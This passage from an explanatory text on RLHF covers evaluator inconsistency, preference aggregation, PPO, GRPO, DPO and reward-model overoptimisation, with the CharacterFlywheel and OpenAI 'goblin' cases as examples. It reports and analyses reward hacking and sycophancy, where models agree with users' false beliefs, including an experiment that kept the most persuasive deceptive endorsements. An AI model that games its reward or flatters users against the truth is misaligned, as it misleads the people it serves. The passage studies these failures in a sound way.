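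Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. They counted a person as inconsistent if their scores for two near-identical items differed by at least 15 points out of 100. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure overstates error, because more than half of those judgments concerned pairs in which one prompt really was worse. On the three pairs that the team considered equivalent, 29% of judgments differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems.

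The team then examined the 44 PRISM cases in which someone had scored the same prompt and answer at least 15 points apart. It classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled opinion. One person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. The results suggest that it isn't worth paying people to grade greetings on a 100-point scale. Non-attitudes made up 57% of these cases, but their share of all ratings could be different because the team looked only at scores that had changed.

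To see whether inconsistency affects pooled labels, Ghafouri's team sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, it divided the variance of their ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random set of their ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators, those with lower ratios, rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. The paper reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

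The reliability of the 18.6% figure is unclear. The appendix describes a simulation with five annotators per prompt and a cut-off of 50 points. Groups from the more consistent half reversed the verdict of groups drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and groups from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The appendix does not show how 18.6% follows from these counts, or how often two groups from the same pool would disagree by chance.

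The measure is also doubtful because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates everything about self-harm at 95 gets a low ratio, while someone who distinguishes a request for help from a request for methods gets a higher one. Filtering on this ratio could remove careful people along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

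Repeating questions is a more direct test. The paper suggests showing each evaluator 5–8% of items a second time, at least 20 items later, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. In its example, five people label 2,000 items each at 50 cents a label, and repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. An "unsure" button also helps, as long as evaluators don't lose pay for pressing it. Rewording some items catches evaluators whose answers depend on the phrasing. None of these checks would catch an evaluator who always reads "helpful" as "informative".

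### Real differences

Some people hold firm, conflicting opinions, and asking them again will only confirm those opinions. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in Malaysia in *Hidden Consensus*. In one of their examples, a Malaysian may date the country's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

The team based its prompts on Malaysian online discussions of subjects such as religion, language and work, and had three language models each answer every prompt. Twenty participants marked answers as acceptable or not, with a short reason. They could accept all three answers to a prompt or none. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts, which gave 321 sets of judgments.

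Participants accepted more than one answer in 225 of those sets (70%). On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three judges. Chua and colleagues call the runners-up a "hidden consensus" that a developer loses by keeping only the most popular answer. For instance, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

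The 79% isn't evidence of shared cultural standards, because it follows from how readily participants accepted answers. They accepted 625 of 963, or 65%. If each participant had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence, but the paper presents only a few as illustrations. This calculation doesn't undermine the finding that most people accept several answers, which matters for RLHF. If a developer makes people choose between two acceptable answers, the data will show a preference even when people don't have one.

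A reward model can also give two acceptable answers nearly equal scores, so it does not have to discard the runner-up, as Chua's team assumes it does. The runner-up may still be lost later, if training pushes the policy towards whichever answer scores slightly higher. Chua's team did not train a reward model or a policy, so the study cannot show how large that loss would be.

### What one reward does with a divided population

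The harm is greater when an answer helps many people slightly and hurts fewer people badly. Suppose that 70% of users gain 1 unit from answer A compared with answer B, and the other 30% lose 10. The average effect of A is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10, or −2.3. But if everyone votes for the answer that suits them, A wins 70:30, and the Bradley–Terry model scores A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training will then make the policy more likely to give A.

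*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical but plausible chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families, and these users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. The reward model therefore learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grant. This saves most users a few seconds of reading, but some poorer students never learn how they could pay for college.

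Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by *Borda count*, which here means the average probability that an answer beats another. The proof assumes unlimited data, every pair of answers coming up equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns one point from each voter for every rival the voter ranks lower. The scores follow this ranking because, at the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for each answer match its actual wins, so an answer with more wins needs a higher score.

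With two answers, the Borda count is the share of votes each receives, but with more, it can give the highest score to an answer that a majority ranks below another. If the example also includes answers C and D, the 70% might rank the four A, B, C, D, while the 30% rank them B, C, D, A. Answer A beats each rival 70% of the time, so its average is 70%. Answer B beats A only 30% of the time but always beats C and D, so its average is about 77%. B now gets the higher score, although 70% of people still prefer A to B.

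In this case, the extra answers happened to give the minority a way to show how much it disliked A. If the 30% had ranked A second, A would have stayed on top. The rule also rewards dishonesty, since the 70% could restore A to first place by pretending that B was the worst of the four.

Pooling orders answers by average benefit when people vary around the average in the same way for every answer, as is often true of ordinary random error. The 70:30 case doesn't meet this condition, because A divides people far more than B does. Siththaranjan's team also proves that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. For example, if the 30% had lost 0.1 instead of 10, the votes would have been the same, but the average effect of A would have been +0.67.

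### Remedies and their costs

Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, so a developer could ask them to rate how much each answer helps or harms. Fitting a model to these ratings by least squares recovers the average rating. But this assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

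Their own proposal, distributional preference learning, still learns from comparisons but gives each answer a range of scores. A wide range shows that something missing from the data, such as who was judging, affects the verdict. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The best distributional version, which scored each answer by the bottom of its range, did so on 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Using the low end makes sense for safety, but for contested opinions it would penalise any answer that a minority strongly disliked, however much everyone else valued it.

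Group-aware methods keep a separate reward for each group and then combine them. One way is to maximise the reward of the worst-served group, which would choose B in the 70:30 example. It would also choose B if 1% of people lost slightly from A and the other 99% gained a great deal. Groups' scores are also hard to compare. The more a group's members agree, the further apart its fitted scores lie, so a large gap may reflect agreement rather than strong feeling. Someone must also decide what the groups are, because real evaluators don't come already sorted into equal groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) tests a group-aware method on 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters, in three groups of 20 that the researchers had programmed to prefer concise, detailed or technical answers.

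Personalised rewards avoid the need to sort people into fixed groups. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a model trained on pooled preferences gives the 40% the wrong style every time. A developer can instead learn a numerical profile of each user, train a small add-on to the model for each one, or put the user's stated preferences and past conversations into the prompt. Gârbacea claims that this helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off.

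That claim is convincing for length or tone, where an answer affects mainly the person who asked. Personalisation would also solve the Pell Grant case if the system could tell who needed the information. The claim fails where an answer can harm other people. Gârbacea accepts this and would keep universal safety limits. Gârbacea also lists filter bubbles, the entrenchment of a user's existing values and psychological manipulation as risks. One user supplies few judgments, so a personal reward loses much of the benefit of pooling unless it also uses judgments from similar users. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a developer should first check whether the user has a stable preference to learn. Chua and colleagues object that group-aware and personalised methods may still settle on one answer per prompt.

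Coyne's remedy is to split the judgment into parts and choose the evaluators' role for each. Doctors could supply evidence about medical accuracy, and a majority vote among them may be adequate. The developer would record what percentage of a community finds something offensive, because it wants to know how divided the community is. Contractors could extend the company's policy on style. A representative panel might have authority over how to trade helpfulness against the risk of harm.

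Training still needs one number per answer, so someone has to decide how much weight each part gets, as Wu's team did for relevance and completeness. If the developer sets those weights and also writes the questions, the panel may have little authority. Coyne replies that organisations can bind themselves, as governments do when they create independent agencies. A panel would have that kind of independence only if the developer accepted results it disliked.

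## Training the model against the reward and deciding when to stop

The reward model gives each answer a single score, however the developer weighs the evaluators' judgments. The KL penalty limits how far training can push the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates, but developers still have to decide how strong to make the penalty and when to stop training.

### The objective and its solution

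For each prompt, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL

where the average covers the policy's own answers. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the same answers, of ln(policy's probability / reference model's probability). It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gave. β sets the price of each unit of KL. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

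The objective has an exact solution:

best probability for an answer = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of reference probability × exp(reward / β) over every possible answer to the prompt. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and evaluators prefer A by 60:40. The Bradley–Terry fit then scores A 0.405 higher than B. If β is 1, the odds of A to B become e^0.405, or 1.5 to 1, so the policy gives A 60% of the time, matching the evaluators. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the policy gives A 98.3% of the time. Training can thus lose the runner-up answers that most of Chua's Malaysian participants also accepted.

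The policy stops at 98.3% because going further would raise the penalty more than the reward. Moving from 50% to 98.3% raises the average reward by 0.196 and the penalty by 0.061. Going on to 100% would add 0.007 to the reward and 0.009 to the penalty.

The reference model's probabilities still matter. If it had produced B 100 times as often as A, the policy would still produce B about 1.7 times as often as A. The right value of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A value that worked in one project may be far too low in another.

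### Policy-gradient training with PPO and GRPO

A developer can't compute the solution directly, because Z sums over every text the model could write. Reinforcement learning approximates it with *policy-gradient* methods, which make answers more probable when they earn a higher reward than expected.

The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes an answer to the career question one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward model scores the finished answer. At each token, the algorithm also subtracts β × ln(policy's probability / reference probability) from the reward, so the penalty falls on the tokens where the policy has departed from the reference model. A separate network, the *value model*, uses the text so far to estimate how much reward is still to come. The *advantage* of a token measures how much better or worse the outcome was than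 the value model's estimate. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

One batch of answers is a noisy guide, so PPO limits how much each update can change. It divides a token's new probability by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and then maximises the smaller of two quantities:

ratio × advantage, and clipped ratio × advantage

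The clipped ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage started at a probability of 10%, the objective stops rewarding increases once the token reaches 12%. The objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes as a pessimistic bound. If an update wrongly lowers the token's probability to 5%, the unclipped term is smaller, so the objective still rewards raising it.

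Clipping compares the policy with its own recent version, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model. Many small steps, each allowed by clipping, can still add up to a large change from the starting policy.

PPO needs a lot of memory and computation because its value model is usually about as large as the policy. The value model is also hard to train, since the reward model usually scores only the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't use a value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question (64 in that project), and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage of every token in the answer.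 GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but subtracts the KL penalty directly from the objective instead of from the reward at each token.

If four answers to a prompt score 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, their advantages in GRPO are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Scores of 0.60, 0.61, 0.61 and 0.62 give the same advantages, so when answers are almost equal, GRPO can push the model strongly based on differences that are mostly noise. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that how GRPO computes advantages involves trade-offs in bias, and that developers often run it with far more answers per prompt than PPO.

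The choice of prompts matters too. Nie and colleagues favoured prompts whose answers received widely varying scores. Choosing prompts with the lowest average scores worked badly, because longer conversations scored lower for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and romantic and other role-play prompts became overrepresented fourfold. The Bradley–Terry loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't keep scores comparable between prompts.

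### DPO from the same solution

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the exact solution and works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

reward = β × ln(policy's probability / reference probability) + β × ln Z

Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The difference in reward between the preferred and the rejected answer is therefore

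d = β × (log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer)

where an answer's log-ratio is ln(policy's probability / reference probability). Rafailov and colleagues put this d into the Bradley–Terry loss. Training then adjusts the policy's own probabilities until they predict the evaluators' choices, and nobody has to compute Z. In the 60:40 example, d has to be 0.405. If β is 0.1, the difference in brackets is 4.05, and the policy again favours A by about 58 to 1.

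Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The step is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the rejected answer higher. Rafailov's team found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

In practice, DPO and reinforcement learning can give different results. A single verdict on a pair sets no limit on d, so DPO training can keep pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero whatever the value of β. DPO's loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers, so the preferred answer can become less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these methods, calls this fault likelihood displacement.

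A developer can also apply the DPO loss to answers that the policy has just written. Nie's team trained the same starting model on the same data with this "online DPO" and with GRPO, and compared the results in a test on real users. GRPO gave 1.52% more *engagement breadth*, the average share of periods in which users engaged at all. The team suggests that GRPO did better because it uses the scores of all the answers in a group.

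### Why more training can make answers worse

An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training reinforces both kinds of answer. *Overoptimisation* occurs when further training raises the score but lowers real quality.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explains why random error alone does not account for the fall in quality. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above average are then, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. So quality still rises, but half as fast as the score. A fall requires something else, such as answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model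 may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Tracking this would have taken a very large number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as better. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against the small models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

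They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With both, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

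reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The a terms describe the gains and the b terms the damage, and their values differ between the two methods. Gao's team chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives the best-of-n formula for both methods, but Gao's team found a different one for reinforcement learning.

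The formulas also indicate how far optimization can go past the peak before the gains disappear. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run about 2.7 times as long as the one that reaches the peak would lose everything it had gained.

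KL is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n, however. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for PPO could be far too high for best-of-n.

Larger reward models had smaller b terms, so their gold scores peaked higher. More data also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

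The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Its effect was like stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If the result holds generally, raising β does not remove the need to check the answers.

The gold model in the experiment was right by definition, so the experiment leaves out failures that arise because real evaluators can prefer answers that only look good. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

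### Later evidence and remedies

Gao's team found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, moving further gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL.

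M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data can at most identify the best of those answers. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, with noise-free labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for M. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the experiment is weak evidence for the square root. It is still good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply.

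The theory also treats each answer's quality as independent of the others', so it leaves out the shared features that make pooling work. The experiments used real reward models and so include the effect of these features, but they only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human judgments and policy training to future work.

DPO drops the separate reward model but can still overoptimise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports this happening even before training has gone through the data once. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion under methods of this kind. This is compatible with Gao's finding that policy size hardly mattered, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so making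 one larger makes the other larger too.

One common remedy is an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained separately. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends this as a practical way to estimate uncertainty. Suppose three models score one answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 1.0, 1.0 and 4.0. Both average 2.0, but a cautious developer would use each answer's lowest score and prefer the first. This helps when the models make different mistakes. If they all learned from comparisons in which the better answer was usually longer, they may all overrate length. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Aouad's team cites, concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Using the lowest score can also reduce accuracy on helpfulness somewhat, as Siththaranjan's low-end scores did.

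Collecting new judgments of the current policy's answers addresses the cause more directly. Under Gao's formula, splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b × d × ln k to the gold score. At the distance where a single round peaks, the gold score is b × d, so three rounds would roughly double it. This assumes that a and b stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

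Meta's reward models improved with new data, though the results don't measure the benefit in terms of Gao's formula. Adding the October 2024 comparisons to the training data raised accuracy on that batch from 57.2% to 72.1%, while accuracy on the September batch fell by only a point. Nie's team also trained the same model on prompts from recent conversations instead of prompts from conversations with earlier versions. This raised breadth by 1.6% and *engagement depth*, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all, by 10.6%.

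*DeepSeekMath* describes a cycle that retrains the reward model on new answers mixed with 10% old data. At the start of each round, the current policy also becomes the reference model. This lets the policy keep improving, but the KL penalty no longer measures how far the policy has moved from the original model.

### The failure of CharacterFlywheel's version 12

Version 12 of CharacterFlywheel is an unusually well-documented case of overoptimisation in a product. Before releasing a version, Nie's team measured its *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's answer above the previous version's. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% on prompts from users, but only 43.7% on prompts from people working on the product.

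In a seven-day test on real users, breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had moved into areas where the reward model was unreliable and had fitted the user traffic too closely.

The team then adopted a stopping rule. The win rate should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and a large gap between the two win rates is also a warning. Versions 13 to 15 followed the rule, and engagement improved again.

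The 65% limit is specific to Meta's project and is based mainly on one failure. A large improvement in quality would also produce a high win rate, so a fixed limit can reject a good model. The internal figure of 43.7% was the clearer warning because it meant that the new version lost to the old one more often than it won. A developer could have acted on that without knowing the right upper limit.

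Emoji use also jumped in versions 11 and 12. Version 11 was one of the most successful releases, so the jump alone did not mean that a version would fail. Nie's team changed its annotation guidelines and data anyway, and emoji use fell in later versions.

A separate experiment showed that such habits can have a cause other than the reward model. The team removed all emojis from answers before scoring them, so that the reward model could not favor emojis directly. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on, so the team had to clean those prompts too.

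### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward produced a habit that nobody had asked for. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

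The increase became more obvious with GPT-5.4. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions for the model to be playful and enthusiastic. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its responses mentioned the word nearly 80 times as often as other ChatGPT responses did.

The instructions partly explained the habit, but OpenAI suspected that training had strengthened it. The company used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, it gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

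OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, but a small difference could be enough. Suppose adding a goblin to an otherwise identical answer raises its score by 0.2, equivalent to a 55:45 preference for the answer with the goblin. If β is 0.1, the odds of a goblin rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A word that used to appear in 1 answer in 1,000 would now appear in about 7 in 1,000. If the developer made this policy the new reference model and trained it again with the same reward, the word would appear in about 5% of answers, and after a third round in about 29%.

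The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread beyond it. During training, mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. The same policy produces both kinds of answer, so training it in one setting can change how it writes in others. OpenAI also found many examples containing the two words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. It describes a loop in which the reward makes a word more common, and later training teaches the model to imitate answers containing it. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

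OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. The search also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were verbal habits, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against the habit to the model's prompt in Codex.

The comparison of scores is strong evidence that the reward favoured the words. The evidence for how the habit spread is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the reward to see whether the mentions of goblins disappeared. OpenAI also doesn't say whether people's preferences shaped the Nerdy reward. But a reward model trained on preferences could accidentally learn to favour a word in the same way, and developers could trace the problem with the same comparison.

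### Warning signs and responses

A developer can't tell from the reward alone when to stop training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test from the quality of the policy trained with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking the final model with new human judgments, prompts designed to cause failures, and tests of safety and calibration (how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy). A developer who also saves copies of the policy during training and has people compare them can return to the best one.

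| Sign | Action |
|---|---|
| The reward keeps rising, but new human judgments level off or get worse | Return to the saved copy that people judged best. Collect comparisons of current answers before training further. |
| The win rate is far above its usual range, or is high on one kind of traffic and below 50% on another | Delay the release and read the answers behind the difference. Shorten the next run or raise β. |
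| The reward model is close to guessing on the newest comparisons | Retrain it on new comparisons, keeping some old ones, before continuing reinforcement learning. |
| A word, format or emoji becomes much more common, or answers get longer | Compare the rewards of answers to the same prompt with and without the feature. If the reward favours it, correct the reward. If not, check the prompts and fine-tuning data. |
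| Answers to the same prompt become nearly identical | Strengthen the KL penalty, or return to an earlier copy with more varied answers. |
| During DPO, the preferred answers themselves become less likely | Add a term that keeps their probability up, or use a variant of DPO that limits the gap between the two answers. |

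## Errors that evaluators share

New human judgments can reveal that training has gone too far only if the evaluators can see the fault. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of evaluators prefer a flattering answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the mistake. In a sample of 100 judgments, the flattering answer will usually get between 50% and 70%, so a developer might see a tie by chance. In a sample of 10,000, it will usually get between 59% and 61%. The extra 9,900 judgments reduce the random error but not the evaluators' shared bias, so a reward model trained on them will more reliably score flattery higher.

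Training then magnifies the preference, as it turned a 60:40 split into odds of 58 to 1 with β at 0.1. By the same calculation, if the reference model flatters the user in 10% of its answers, the trained policy does so in about 86%.

### When training makes flattery more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that this can happen even with unlimited data and perfect training. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In the notation used for the KL penalty above, their result for one prompt is

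change in share of sycophantic answers = p × (1 − p) × (F − C) / Z

where p is the reference model's share of sycophantic answers, F is the average of exp(reward / β) over those answers, C is the same average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy rises whenever F is larger than C.

Shapira and colleagues note that the effect vanishes if the reference model stays within its knowledge, because p is then close to zero. This protection is limited, because with the same rewards and a β of 0.1, a starting share of 1% still grows to about 37%.

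With gentle training, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. With harder training, a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of sycophantic answers score 0 and the most charming 10% score 3. Corrections score higher on average. With gentler training, where β is 2, C is 1.65 and F is 1.35, so sycophancy falls. With harder training, where β is 1, C is 2.72 and F is 2.91, so sycophancy rises, which a developer who checks only average scores would miss.

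Shapira's team tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, and public reward models scored them all. Endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the best-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The reward models were right on most prompts, but the overall effect of training depends on the mix of prompts. The answers came from a model instructed to agree or correct, so the percentage may differ for answers written without such instructions.

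### What evaluators reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for sycophantic answers in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then fitted a model to predict people's choices from these features, and it got 71.3% of held-out choices right, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

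Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer evaluators preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance. The bias toward agreement is therefore modest, though training can amplify it considerably.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. Five crowd workers compared each pair of answers without looking anything up. One answer endorsed the misconception and the other explained why it was wrong. The workers usually preferred the correct answer, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the endorsement on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. These endorsements were unusually persuasive because the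 team had told a model to deceive people and kept the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The experiment shows how evaluators respond to skilled flattery, but provides little evidence of how often they encounter it.

Counting agreement can mislead because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore used a language model to judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The study compared HH-RLHF with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers, and with Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

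The preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of HH-RLHF pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of the gap came from cases where agreeing was right, such as when users made accurate factual claims. But when users made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

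Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that people just like being flattered. That seems right, but it is only partly reassuring because, as they point out, a reward model can learn from many deserved agreements that agreement in general is good, and then reward agreement with false claims. They did not train any models, so they could not measure how often this happens.

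The differences between datasets also mean that shared error depends on who judges. Shapira's team conjectures that people who judge answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models, because they are likely to hold the misconception in the prompt. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and the 23.4-point gap fits the conjecture. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison does not test it.

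### How much preference training adds

Training models to satisfy these preferences has had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma's team found that some kinds rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, including kinder feedback on arguments the user liked. Yet choosing the best of up to 32 answers with the same reward model reduced two other kinds. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

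In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case against blaming preferences for sycophancy. They tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Three benchmarks measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, how often it sided with the user's opinions, and how often it validated users who asked for advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons between model and benchmark, by 4.2 points on average.

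The 92% figure understates the preference stage's role in some cases, because it includes sycophancy present before any post-training. Tülu 3 sided with users' opinions 72.1% of the time before fine-tuning, 84.8% after it and 92.0% after preference training. The fine-tuned score is 92% of the final one, but preference training accounted for more than a third of the total rise. On the pressure benchmark, preference training instead lowered the scores of both Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 by more than five points.

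Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that models that had themselves undergone preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so human preferences could have entered during fine-tuning. Their results still rule out the claim that preference training always makes a model more sycophantic, and they suggest that fixing only the preference data will leave much of the sycophancy in place.

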